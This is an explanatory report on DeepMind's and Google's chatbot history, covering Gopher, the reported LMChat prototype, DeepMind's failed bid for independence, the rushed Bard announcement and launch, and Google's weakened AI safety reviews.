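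AlphaFold went much better, and it shows how hard Hassabis could push when he wanted a result. After two years, DeepMind had the best system for predicting protein shapes. The head of the team wanted to declare success and stop, because he thought they couldn't make the predictions accurate enough for designing medicines. Hassabis sat in on the scientists' meetings to find out whether they still had plenty of ideas. They did, so he put someone else in charge, and the team kept working until it succeeded.

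DeepMind's standard way of finishing projects like this was to form a "strike team", a method Hassabis had brought from the video game industry. Researchers would stop following their own ideas and work together on one codebase towards a fixed goal. DeepMind did this for AlphaGo and AlphaFold, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby. Before ChatGPT's release, DeepMind doesn't appear to have set up a similar team to turn a chatbot into a product.

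### Why Hassabis doubted that text was enough

In his business plan for DeepMind, Hassabis called the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" influential but mistaken, according to an excerpt from Mallaby's book in UX Magazine.

One was the grounding problem. An AI system of the 1990s might contain the statement that a dog has legs, but it couldn't connect the word "legs" with the legs in a picture of a dog. Hassabis thought a machine could read all of Wikipedia and still not understand weight, because people learn about weight by picking things up. He thought it would need a robot's body or a simulated world to act in before it could understand the world. This helps explain why DeepMind worked so much on games.

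He also thought human behaviour was too varied for any collection of text to cover. He told Mallaby that five or ten years earlier he might have guessed that describing it all would take 10⁵⁰ bits of information. He now puts the number of possible human experiences at around ten trillion (10¹³), because the roughly fourteen trillion words on the internet seem to capture most of them. The argument is loose, since the amount of text a model needs doesn't measure how many different things people can do. But if his earlier guess had been even roughly right, no laboratory could have gathered enough text.

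Mallaby says that Hassabis thought OpenAI's first two GPT models, released in 2018 and 2019, were a dead end, and changed his mind in 2020 when GPT-3 gave answers that looked intelligent rather than copied. Hassabis, who now calls language models "unreasonably effective", came to believe that text contains a lot of knowledge about the physical world because the people who wrote it live there. Human feedback adds more, since the people who rate a model's answers also have physical experience, such as picking up glasses and falling over.

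If Mallaby has the date right, these doubts explain only part of DeepMind's behaviour. GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, and DeepMind began training Gopher that November. The doubts are a good explanation for why OpenAI built a very large language model first, but a poor one for why DeepMind kept Gopher private, because by then Hassabis no longer thought such models were a dead end.

Hassabis could have accepted that language models worked without wanting to spend his time on them. In August 2026, just after he had stepped back from running the laboratory, a reviewer on the Substack *Book Review* argued that language models were never central to DeepMind's strategy, and that Hassabis the scientist had no interest in them because improving them mostly meant using more tricks at a larger scale. This is probably an exaggeration, since DeepMind trained more than 400 models for the Chinchilla study.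 But it fits Hassabis's complaint in 2023 that the solution to language was inelegant. According to TBPN Digest, he has also told Mallaby several times that building Gemini is no longer a distraction from research on general intelligence, which suggests that he once saw this kind of work as a distraction.

### Papers rather than products

Many of Hassabis's colleagues shared his tastes. They disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence", Mallaby writes in a passage that the LessWrong *Book Review* quotes. The reviewer thinks that in about 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve with size, and so fell behind for a while.

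A former DeepMind employee gives a fuller explanation in the essay *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*. DeepMind liked problems such as Go and protein folding, where everyone would know when it had succeeded. GPT-3 didn't solve a problem of this kind. Nobody knew beforehand how much training it would need to become impressive, and test scores didn't capture the eerie experience of using it. OpenAI could easily have spent a great deal of money on the project and failed.

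The essay argues that a lab that judged itself by papers in top journals and conferences was unlikely to take that risk. Conference reviewers often reject this kind of work as "just engineering". OpenAI hired fewer people with traditional academic backgrounds for GPT-3, had more to prove in 2019, and came to see that the public would judge AI by using it.

The essay's author knew DeepMind from the inside, and Gopher's history supports the argument, although the essay appeared after ChatGPT, when it was easy to admire OpenAI's bet. DeepMind trained Gopher within months of GPT-3, after OpenAI had taken the risk of finding out whether the approach worked. DeepMind then tested Gopher on 152 tasks, mostly multiple-choice. That was sensible for a paper, but DeepMind learned little from it about whether ordinary people would want to use Gopher.

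### Why DeepMind had no consumer business

DeepMind had no urgent need to sell a chatbot, because it could earn money by working for Google. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* reported that DeepMind had no income at first, and that its revenue later grew as it contributed work to Google's products, such as the speech generator WaveNet and features for Android devices. Google already had the phones, users and support staff, so DeepMind's research could reach the public without DeepMind building its own business.

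Google also paid for research that had no immediate use. In *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book, Knowles (2026) writes that Hassabis was free to pursue more or less whatever he liked after the sale. Knowles adds that this arrangement worked less well under Pichai, who was more commercially minded than Google's founders.

Hassabis did know how to make things for the public. As a teenager he wrote the software for Theme Park, a game that sold more than five million copies. He later founded a games company, Elixir, but ruined it by demanding more advanced technology than his engineers could deliver. Of DeepMind's founders, Suleyman was the most interested in everyday uses of AI. According to the Substack *Book Review*, he talked to nurses and found that they needed better pagers, while Hassabis dreamed of solving protein folding. Suleyman had left for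 Google by the time DeepMind had a large language model.

Hassabis also secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind to compete with the investor Jim Simons, according to TBPN Digest. A successful fund could have given DeepMind its own income without having to serve customers.

DeepMind's lack of a consumer business was therefore partly a choice, but it made it harder to change plans later. A team that wanted to launch a chatbot in 2021 would have had to persuade either its own managers to pay for a public service or a Google division to adopt it. Neither was impossible, since OpenAI had also started without customers, but OpenAI, unlike DeepMind, needed the money.

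### The researchers who left

Some of the people who built DeepMind's language models soon left for companies more interested in products. By an informal count about a year after the Chinchilla paper, six of its 22 authors (27%) had left, four for OpenAI and two for start-ups. By the same count, OpenAI had lost 13 or 14 of the 30 GPT-3 authors over two and three-quarter years, or about 20% a year.

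The groups are too small for the difference between these rates to mean much. If one more Chinchilla author had stayed, DeepMind's rate would have been 23%. Where the departing authors went is more revealing, because eight of those who worked on GPT-3 had gone to Anthropic and none to Google or DeepMind.

DeepMind was losing some of the researchers it would have needed to build a good chatbot, but the count of departures doesn't include their reasons for leaving. Some may have been protesting against DeepMind's caution, especially since De Freitas and Shazeer left Google after failing to get LaMDA released. They could also have moved for higher pay, shares in a growing company or more interesting work. The departures are therefore not enough to show that these researchers had asked to launch a chatbot.

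### The bid for independence

DeepMind's leaders had worried about Google's control since it bought the company in 2014. Hassabis had bargained for an oversight committee, and he invited Elon Musk to join it. The committee held a meeting at Musk's company SpaceX. Mallaby writes that Musk and another guest, the investor Reid Hoffman, heard DeepMind's plans there and then used that knowledge to "double-cross" Hassabis by backing OpenAI. The LessWrong *Book Review* also mentions significant tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017.

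DeepMind's managers then suggested changing the company's legal position by spinning off part of it or adopting a legal structure used by non-profit groups, according to Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. They argued that research this sensitive needed an independent structure and that one company should not control powerful AI. The talks had lasted for years, according to the Wall Street Journal's reporting in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, while Analytics India Magazine reported that they had lasted two years.

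In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks about DeepMind's independence. The Journal broke the news on 21 May. Singh reported that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

The talks ended about four months after DeepMind finished training Gopher and seven months before it published the results. The timing may be a coincidence, since DeepMind's stated aim was to control how powerful AI was used, and the reports don't mention a plan to sell chatbots. A non-profit structure would also have been an odd choice for a company that mainly wanted to launch products, though OpenAI combined a non-profit structure with product launches.

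DeepMind could still make many decisions for itself. It chose most of its research, and its own committee and executives discussed whether to publish Chinchilla. In 2021 it also made AlphaFold's protein predictions free to everyone, so it could give away something valuable, at least when the release didn't compete with a Google product.

The reports of the talks don't cover what would have happened if DeepMind had wanted to release a chatbot. The best clue is Lila Ibrahim's remark to TIME that DeepMind and Alphabet had not yet disagreed over the red lines, but she was talking about Google going too far with DeepMind's technology, not about Google holding DeepMind back. Hassabis's plan for a private beta of Sparrow suggests that by January 2023 he thought he could get permission for a small test, though by then ChatGPT had given Google a reason to agree.

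When Google rearranged its AI leadership in August 2026, The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) reported fresh concerns that Google was absorbing DeepMind.

### What Sottiaux said about LMChat

In early August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux posted on X that DeepMind had built a product similar to ChatGPT a year before ChatGPT launched. Sottiaux leads engineering on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and previously spent six years at DeepMind. According to his account, as summarised in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026), DeepMind first called the chatbot LMChat, later gave it other internal names, and never launched it because of worries that it would compete with Google Search. Sottiaux also said that Google had a rule against DeepMind releasing products that could disrupt Google's existing business.

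LMChat plausibly existed. A year before ChatGPT's launch, around November 2021, DeepMind was preparing to publish Gopher and had already tried it as a chatbot. LMChat may have been a version of Gopher with a chat window or an early step towards Sparrow, but this is unclear from Sottiaux's account. Hassabis has said that every major laboratory had equivalent systems when ChatGPT launched and that OpenAI simply released its system first, according to The Times of India's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT 'launch' in November 2022*.

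LMChat may have been "similar to ChatGPT" in appearance but much worse at answering questions. Gopher was still an unreliable chatbot in late 2021, and Sparrow's training with human feedback came later. DeepMind hasn't published any LMChat conversations or test results, so outsiders can't tell whether it was good enough to launch.

The rule that Sottiaux described would explain why DeepMind released AlphaFold but not LMChat or Sparrow, since a chatbot that answers questions is an obvious threat to a search engine and a protein database is not. Unlike the managers' lack of interest, the rule would also have stopped a DeepMind team that badly wanted to launch.

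But a rule about disruptive products would not explain why DeepMind didn't share Gopher with even a few outside researchers, which would not have threatened search. The rule also isn't needed to explain why Google would have refused a DeepMind chatbot, since its executives turned down LaMDA, which wasn't built at DeepMind. If the rule was still in force in January 2023, it is surprising that Hassabis talked openly about releasing Sparrow, a chatbot designed to answer factual questions. Google may have relaxed the rule after ChatGPT came out, or the rule may have been more of an understanding than a strict ban.

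### Can anyone confirm the rule?

Sottiaux was well placed to know about the chatbot, because he worked on AI infrastructure and machine-learning engineering at DeepMind and was one of the Gopher paper's many authors. As an engineer, he was less likely to know why executives made their decisions. He might have heard about the rule only from a manager, who might have simplified it or used it as an excuse. In the reported account, he doesn't identify anyone who asked to launch LMChat or anyone who refused, and he doesn't say whether the rule was in writing. Former Google employees, by contrast, have described several specific requests to release LaMDA.

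Another reason for caution is that he now works at OpenAI, which competes with Google for customers and engineers, and his story makes Google look like a company that fails to release good products. He was also recalling events from nearly five years earlier. On the other hand, someone who only wanted to promote OpenAI would have little reason to say that DeepMind had built a similar chatbot first.

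No one else has publicly confirmed the rule. Suleyman comes closest, recalling colleagues who feared for the search business, which Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO says Google nearly launched ChatGPT before OpenAI* also reported. This makes Sottiaux's explanation more plausible, but Suleyman was talking about LaMDA and didn't mention LMChat or a rule for DeepMind.

Mallaby, who spoke to about a hundred people in and around DeepMind, gives a different reason for Google's delay. According to TBPN Digest's summary, Google held back its working prototypes in 2022 because it feared that made-up answers would damage its reputation for reliable information. Google could also have had a rule to protect search, but this fear isn't evidence of one.

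Nobody has published a document containing the rule, and Google doesn't appear to have replied to Sottiaux. Pichai had already said that Google didn't launch first because its chatbot still gave dangerous or inconsistent answers and needed more training with human feedback, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai*. He was talking about Google's system, but LMChat may well have had the same weakness in 2021. Pichai would also have had good reason not to mention a rule that protected search, if there was one.

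Jeff Dean has not confirmed the story, though some of the coverage makes it look as if he has. The link between LMChat and the chatbot Dean described comes from Sottiaux and from reports that put the two accounts side by side. Dean was recalling Meena, which Google's own researchers had built by January 2020, well before the date Sottiaux gives for LMChat. He also gave different reasons for not releasing it, blaming wrong answers and safety problems, as Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026) reported. Dean might still not want to embarrass Google, which is investing in the company he is leaving to start, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

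LMChat probably existed, and at least some people at DeepMind probably believed that Google would not let them compete with search. Sottiaux is the only source for the formal rule. Even if he is right, the engineers who built LMChat may have wanted to launch it more than Hassabis did. A dated request to release the chatbot, with the name of whoever turned it down, would be much better evidence that DeepMind wanted to launch and Google stopped it.

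## How did ChatGPT push Google into announcing and launching Bard?

In early November 2022, Google still thought it would be irresponsible to release a chatbot to everyone. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that Google did not want to let people produce material "en masse without any controls", at least "not at this stage" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). OpenAI launched ChatGPT four weeks later. After ChatGPT's launch, Google took 68 days to announce Bard and 111 days to begin giving the public access.

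Ghahramani gave the interview before ChatGPT came out, so he wasn't making excuses for Google losing to it. Google was letting very few outsiders use LaMDA at the time. They included people who had registered for AI Test Kitchen and several authors invited to try a writing assistant built on the model. Some found it handy for research, such as listing breeds of rabbit, but it wrote dull sentences full of clichés. The novelist Robin Sloan, who got little use out of it, believed Google was being "thoughtful and cautious".

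### The code red

ChatGPT spread faster than anyone at OpenAI or Google had expected. Sam Altman said it had passed a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Newsio (2022) reported Altman's warning that it was "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now". A small company could launch a product with that warning more easily than Google could, because people used Google to look up facts. At the December staff meeting where Dean talked about reputational risk, Pichai said Google had "a lot" planned for 2023 and had to be both bold and responsible.

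Less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel that included Dean and the chief legal officer, Kent Walker, reviewed the company's AI projects, according to a New York Times report reprinted by Deccan Herald. Pichai held a series of meetings on AI strategy and changed the plans of many groups. Grant and Metz, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported that Google had reassigned teams to help develop and release AI products until its conference in May. Some came from research and some from Trust and Safety, whose staff normally looked for problems in products.

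People inside Google called this emergency the "code red." Grant and Metz wrote that Google's management declared it, while the Deccan Herald report named Pichai. Either way, he was clearly in charge of the response. One executive described the work as make or break for Google's future.

Pichai also asked Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help. They had left their daily jobs in 2019 and since then had visited the offices mostly to check on experimental projects, such as those in Alphabet's "Other Bets". In December they held several meetings with executives, reviewed the strategy for AI products, approved plans and suggested ways to put more chatbot features into search. Page had long wanted features like these. Around 2008, when a manager showed him a new Gmail feature, Page asked why it couldn't write the email for you.

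The founders' involvement shows how seriously Google took ChatGPT, but the reports don't mention them ordering Bard or setting a date for it. They describe a plan for more than 20 new products in 2023 and a demonstration of a search engine with chatbot features. The named products included an image generator, a tool for trying on clothes in shopping videos, software for writing code and a third version of AI Test Kitchen. None was a chatbot for the general public, though the published list was incomplete.

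Google may still have been thinking of a fairly small release. 9to5Google reported that the December memo mentioned limiting prototypes to 500,000 users, half the number ChatGPT had gained in five days. Google was also considering selling access to LaMDA's chat technology through its cloud division.

The code red grew over the winter to cover most of the company. Google eventually required all its services with more than a billion users to include generative AI within months, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Decoder. Bard was the best-known result of this effort.

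### Microsoft enters the race

ChatGPT was not connected to a search engine, and its information was out of date. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told O'Brien that its answers were too inaccurate and too expensive to produce for it to seriously threaten Google's search business. Google's executives were reacting to what chatbots might become, since they had no sign yet that the company was losing much money to them.

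Microsoft made the threat to Google more immediate. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. By then, The Information had revealed that Microsoft was working on a version of its search engine, Bing, with technology similar to ChatGPT's. Bing had few users compared with Google, so Microsoft had little advertising income to lose if people read answers instead of clicking on links. Microsoft also had the money and computers, which OpenAI alone did not have, to serve a chatbot to a very large audience.

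Hassabis described the situation to Mallaby as a war. In the version quoted in the LessWrong *Book Review*, he said that OpenAI and Microsoft "have literally parked the tanks on the lawn". Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he visited Hassabis right after ChatGPT's launch, when it was going viral, but the review dates the remark to five months after the launch. The later date is more likely, because the quote mentions Microsoft and Mallaby was telling the story aloud more than three years afterwards.

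If Hassabis, DeepMind's leader, made the remark in December 2022, he would have been pressing for a fight while Google was deciding what to do. If he made it as late as the end of April 2023, Google had already launched Bard and announced the merger of its two laboratories. The remark is good evidence that he felt attacked, but its date is too uncertain to count it as a cause of Bard. None of the reports on the December meetings mentions him among the people who made the decisions about Bard.

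### Why Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA

Google assigned its response to ChatGPT to the LaMDA team, which already had a chatbot. In an internal memo, Google told the team that this work "takes precedence over other projects" in the short term, according to CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors*, from 31 January 2023. In the same memo, Google told some employees to stop going to unrelated meetings. The cloud division had its own code red project, called Atlas, and another team was testing a search page that put a written answer above the links.

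Sissie Hsiao, who ran Google Assistant, was in charge of the new chatbot. Wired reported in 2025 that Google had given her a hundred days to build a rival to ChatGPT, and that she had taken about a hundred people from other teams. Her division had experimented with LaMDA in Assistant earlier, when executives would not let the public use the model.

By January, employees were trying a prototype called Apprentice Bard. It looked much like ChatGPT, with a box for questions and a way to give feedback, but it could include recent events in its answers. Google's teams also compared LaMDA with ChatGPT. One test was a riddle in which three women are in a room, two of them have just given birth, and the babies' fathers come in. LaMDA correctly answered that seven people were in the room (three women, two babies and two fathers), while ChatGPT answered five. But ChatGPT wrote a longer and more detailed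 film scene, and according to a note in one document, it would have passed Google's interview for a junior programming job.

Employees had picked out these examples, so they don't show which chatbot was better overall. The prototype's mistakes were easier to judge. A week before Google announced Bard, a tester asked Apprentice Bard whether Google would make more layoffs. It replied that this was unlikely, partly because Google's share price had risen by 70% since January 2022. The price had actually fallen sharply.

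Google built the public version of Bard on a smaller model than the one described in the LaMDA paper. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, explained that this "lightweight" LaMDA needed much less computing power, so Google could offer it to more people and collect more feedback. The computing power needed falls roughly in proportion to the model's size. Google did not publish the smaller model's size, but if it had a tenth of the full model's 137 billion parameters, the same computers could produce about ten times as much text. The Decoder pointed out that such costs matter a great deal to a company that may have to answer hundreds of millions of questions a day.

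Pichai chose to launch Bard with a small model so that it could reach more people. Google had stronger models, including PaLM, as he acknowledged after the launch. The choice made Bard a weaker chatbot, even though people would compare it with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just released.

#### Why not a DeepMind model?

Neither of Google's launch posts explains why it used LaMDA instead of Chinchilla or Sparrow, but LaMDA had practical advantages. It belonged to Google, and its developers had spent years training it to hold conversations and connecting it to search tools. Google's product teams had already used it in Assistant experiments and in AI Test Kitchen. Chinchilla was only a text predictor and would have needed much more training. Sparrow could hold a conversation, but DeepMind had built it mainly to answer factual questions in a few sentences, and the full version wrote eight replies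 for every one it showed.

If Google was most afraid of made-up facts, it also had a reason to choose Sparrow, which quoted its sources. But taking over an unfinished research system from another Alphabet company would probably have used up much of Hsiao's hundred days, even if DeepMind had wanted to hand it over.

No public account describes a plan to put Sparrow into Bard. DeepMind planned a separate private beta for Sparrow, which Hassabis was still discussing in January, but it did not happen. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that DeepMind and Brain were working together on a new model called Gemini by the end of March, after Bard had failed to keep up with ChatGPT. The two laboratories had little reason to keep preparing Sparrow for users once they had started on a much larger model to replace both chatbots.

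### The announcement of 6 February

Pichai announced Bard in a blog post on Monday 6 February. He had promised on an earnings call the week before that people would be able to use Google's language models "very soon". Microsoft was holding an event on 7 February to present the new Bing. Google hasn't said that it chose the date because of Microsoft's event, but it probably did, since Bard wasn't ready for the public and Google could have waited until it was.

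The post mostly described products that the public could not use yet. Google was opening Bard to "trusted testers" and planned to let in the public in the coming weeks. It would start giving developers access to LaMDA in March and would soon add AI-written summaries to search for questions without a single right answer, such as whether the piano or the guitar is easier to learn. Google called these NORA questions, short for "no one right answer", Fox Business reported. They were a sensible place to start, because a summary of different opinions is less likely to be plainly wrong than a statement of fact.

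The advertisement for Bard asked what new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope a parent could tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's suggestions was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers using the Very Large Telescope in Chile had done that in 2004, about 17 years before Webb launched. NASA had announced in 2022 that Webb had taken its own first picture of such a planet, and Bard may have mistaken this for the first picture ever taken of one.

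Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February. Google replied that the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, and that its trusted-tester programme was starting that week. That was a reasonable case for testing chatbots, but it didn't explain how the error got into the advertisement. Google had chosen that answer itself, and anyone who searched for the first picture of an exoplanet could have found the mistake in a minute or two.

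Google's researchers already knew that even the full LaMDA often produced unsupported claims. Bard used a smaller version, so Google had good reason to check each sentence Bard wrote before putting it in an advertisement.

Google held an event in Paris on the same day. Google said it had originally planned the event to present regional search features, but it also showed more of Bard and a search tool that wrote answers. Viewers who had watched Microsoft's presentation the day before could compare the two companies. Microsoft had already started admitting people from a waiting list for the new Bing, while Google still had no release date for Bard.

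Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% that day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. Headlines blamed the telescope error, but the error alone can't explain such a large fall, because a wrong answer about astronomy doesn't reduce Google's income. Investors probably took it as a sign that Google was unprepared, and the Paris event had given them few reasons to think otherwise. Microsoft's presentation turned out to contain factual errors too, but its shares didn't fall by a comparable amount.

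This was close to what Dean had warned staff about in December. People did hold Google to a stricter standard than its competitors, and its reputation suffered. But the harm came from hurriedly announcing a chatbot that almost nobody could use. Checking the advertisement carefully would have prevented it, but keeping LaMDA private for more months would not have.

Many Google employees mocked the announcement on Memegen, the company's internal message board, CNBC reported. A popular post addressed to Pichai called the Bard launch and the recent layoffs "rushed, botched, and myopic". Some of the anger was about the layoffs, as Google had said in January that it would cut 12,000 jobs. In an email later in February, Pichai replied that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market but had earned people's trust over time. Staff were still asking him about Bard in early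 March, Mollman reported.

### Opening Bard in March and May

Google opened Bard on 21 March, six weeks after announcing it. Staff had tested it before the launch, and a manager had overruled a risk evaluation. People in the United States and Britain could join a waiting list, and Google planned to add other countries and languages. Ynetnews' *AI wars* reported that Bard had only a small audience at first.

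Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* called Bard an "early experiment" and described a cap on the number of exchanges in a conversation, like the one Microsoft had put on Bing in February. Bard often offered several drafts of an answer, which made it clearer to users that they weren't getting a single authoritative reply. A "Google it" button opened search results so people could check what Bard said.

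Google handled mistakes much better this time. In the launch post, it showed an answer about house plants in which Bard had given the wrong scientific name for the ZZ plant, and it printed the correct one underneath. It also warned that Bard could repeat stereotypes and present false information confidently, faults that Google had for years treated as reasons not to release a chatbot. OpenAI had given nearly the same warnings with ChatGPT.

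The button and the description of Bard as a "complementary experience" to search also protected Google's main business. Instead of replacing search, Bard sent people there, where they would see advertisements. Putting Bard on a separate website also helped protect Google's reputation, because a wrong answer there did less damage than one at the top of Google's results.

Reviews of Bard were lukewarm. On 30 March, Pichai compared it to a "souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars, according to News Sniffer's *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*. He said Google would soon move Bard from LaMDA to PaLM. Google made the change at about the time the interview came out, mainly to improve Bard's logic and mathematics. Bard still couldn't write computer code, a feature people had liked in ChatGPT from its first day.

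At its conference on 10 May, Google announced that it was changing Bard's model again, to PaLM 2. Tech.co's *Google Bard Swats Pesky Bug but AI Chatbot Still Seeing Double* reported that users had trouble confirming this, because an error in Bard's activity page kept labelling past chats as LaMDA and Bard gave unreliable answers about which model it used. Google also dropped the waiting list and opened Bard in more than 180 countries and territories, but Bard didn't reach the European Union until July.

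| Date | Days since ChatGPT's launch | Model behind Bard | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 32–62 | LaMDA, under the name Apprentice Bard | Employees |
| 6 February | 68 | Lightweight LaMDA | Trusted testers |
| 21 March | 111 | Lightweight LaMDA | People on a waiting list in the US and UK |
| Around the end of March | About 120 | A PaLM model | People on a waiting list in the US and UK |
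| 10 May | 161 | PaLM 2 | The public in more than 180 countries and territories |

Bard went through three models in about seven weeks. Google could have launched it with PaLM by waiting until April, or with PaLM 2 by keeping to the conference date it had set in December for other products. Waiting would have avoided most of the criticism that Bard was underpowered, but Microsoft and OpenAI would have gone longer without competition from Google. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much better model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, a week before Bard opened.

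Google took far longer to catch up than to launch Bard. Nolan (2026) writes in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google's Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, and that OpenAI then declared its own code red.

### Was Bard rushed?

Google had been working on chatbots for years before ChatGPT, so it did not build Bard from nothing in the 111 days between ChatGPT's launch and Bard's opening. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom Page hired in 2013, had built several chatbots at Google, including one based on a character in a novel he was writing. De Freitas started Meena around 2018. Google had announced LaMDA 22 months before it opened Bard, and by then employees had been talking to LaMDA or its predecessor for at least three years.

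But much of that experience was with other models and for other purposes. Google hadn't offered the public open-ended conversations with LaMDA, and Bard used a lightweight version rather than the full model in the published tests. After years of work on LaMDA, engineers could anticipate what kinds of mistakes Bard might make, but not how often the smaller model would make them or what millions of people would ask it.

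Managers also told staff on the project to work at "Bard speed", which meant moving much faster, according to Victor in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*. Google had given Bard more staff and dropped other work for it, so the faster pace didn't necessarily make the work more careless.

The word "rushed" fits the February announcement best. Google advertised a product without checking one of the few answers in the advertisement, a day before its competitor's event and six weeks before most people could use it. The March launch was more careful, with a waiting list, a cap on conversations and an honest account of Bard's faults. But Google launched Bard with a model it knew was weaker than others it had, and replaced that model within about two weeks.

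At a conference in 2025, Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line" (Fortune, 2025). He said the chatbot still had a lot of problems and people wouldn't have been okay with Google releasing it. NDTV quoted him crediting OpenAI with releasing its chatbot first and comparing the surprise to YouTube's appearance in 2006, when Google was working on its own video search.

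His account is ambiguous. He may have meant that Google would have released a chatbot within a few months of ChatGPT's launch anyway. That would have been the spring of 2023, when Bard came out, so ChatGPT would have changed the date little. If he meant a few months after Bard's actual launch, he was admitting that Google had brought it forward. The memo that pulled the LaMDA team off other projects supports the second reading, and so does the fact that the products reported in December did not include a public chatbot.

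It's also doubtful that Google would have launched anything like Bard on its own by the summer of 2023. Its executives had repeatedly turned down LaMDA's developers, and a month before ChatGPT appeared, Ghahramani was still saying that unrestricted access would be irresponsible. It seems more likely that Google would have released a third version of AI Test Kitchen in May, with more activities and more users. Pichai spoke after Google had largely recovered, and it is more comfortable for him to say that Google was a few months late than that it had no plan to launch.

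## What happened to Google's safety reviews during the rush?

While engineers worked at "Bard speed", a small group of Google employees still had the job of checking AI products for possible harm. In March 2023 two of them recommended blocking Bard, and Google launched it anyway.

### How Google reviewed AI products before ChatGPT

Google's AI Principles listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and protecting privacy, and four kinds of AI the company would not build, including weapons. The principles allowed applications that could cause real harm, but only if Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

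The Responsible Innovation team applied the principles to particular products. Jen Gennai, who had helped write the principles, founded and led the team. It had about 30 people by the time Dave (2024) reported on it in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. According to 9to5Google, they included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers.

Google described its review process in a 2022 post, *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. Product teams could ask for advice or bias tests early on and request a full review before launch. Reviewers estimated how much harm the product might do and worked with the team on any serious problems. They could then approve it, with or without conditions, or turn it down. If a new application might affect several parts of Google, the final decision went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, the panel of executives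 that later met about ChatGPT.

Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) defined risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching. Google's example was health software that could help doctors diagnose disease, so the harm it had in mind was to patients, not to its own competitive position.

Many products never went through this process. Bloomberg investigated the reviews in April 2023, using internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers, and Insurance Journal reprinted the article. The table combines Bloomberg's findings with Dave's.

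| Type of review | What it covered | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Every project | Yes |
| Sensitive topics | AI research on biometrics, identity features or children | Yes |
| Research papers | Papers by Google's researchers | Yes |
| Google Cloud | Customer deals and products for release | Yes |
| AI Principles | Most other products and features | No, but teams could ask for one |

The reviewers did have some power. When they examined Imagen, Google's image generator, they worried that people would use it for deepfakes and pornography, so at first even Google's own testers couldn't make pictures of people. The testers complained in 2022, partly because other companies' models already allowed it. Before relaxing the rule, researchers generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software could pick out the realistic ones. They then allowed pictures of people who didn't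 look photorealistic, but Google still kept Imagen from the public.

LaMDA had gone through eleven separate reviews by the end of that year.

### What changed in December 2022

After ChatGPT came out, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told the Advanced Technology Review Council that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. The newspaper heard a recording in which Gennai, who was at the meeting, described it to her staff. She recalled that Walker called releasing the AI "the company priority", asked the executives what worried them and added, "Let's get in line." Some of them replied that they would maintain their safety standards.

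The council was supposed to make the final decision on products like Bard. Its members now knew what the chief executive wanted well before they had a finished chatbot to judge.

Gennai called a meeting of her group in December and suggested that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored products in several categories, including child safety and fairness, its term for reducing bias, to measure whether they were ready for the public. Gennai said child safety would still need 100%, but "on 'fairness,' we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Bloomberg didn't explain how Google calculated the scores, so 85% doesn't necessarily mean that 15% of a chatbot's answers were biased.

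The main thing that changed between November and December was the competition. A lower score may have been realistic. DeepMind had found with Sparrow that training a chatbot to be helpful could make it more biased, and a company that insisted on 99% might never have released one. But this had been just as true in November, when Google was still refusing to release a chatbot to the general public.

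Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also decided the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". Safety and ethics staff said they were told not to get in the way of the new AI tools or try to kill them. The responsible AI team lost at least three people in the January layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. A Google spokesman said responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in it.

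Some of these problems were older than ChatGPT, and the rush put more pressure on people who already found it hard to object. Ethics staff had worried about their jobs since the dispute with Gebru and Mitchell. One former employee told Bloomberg that managers had discouraged work on fairness so often that it affected the employee's performance review. The New York Times reported that in January 2022 Google refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time researcher, publish a paper on the privacy and security risks of very large models.

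### The warnings about Bard

In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

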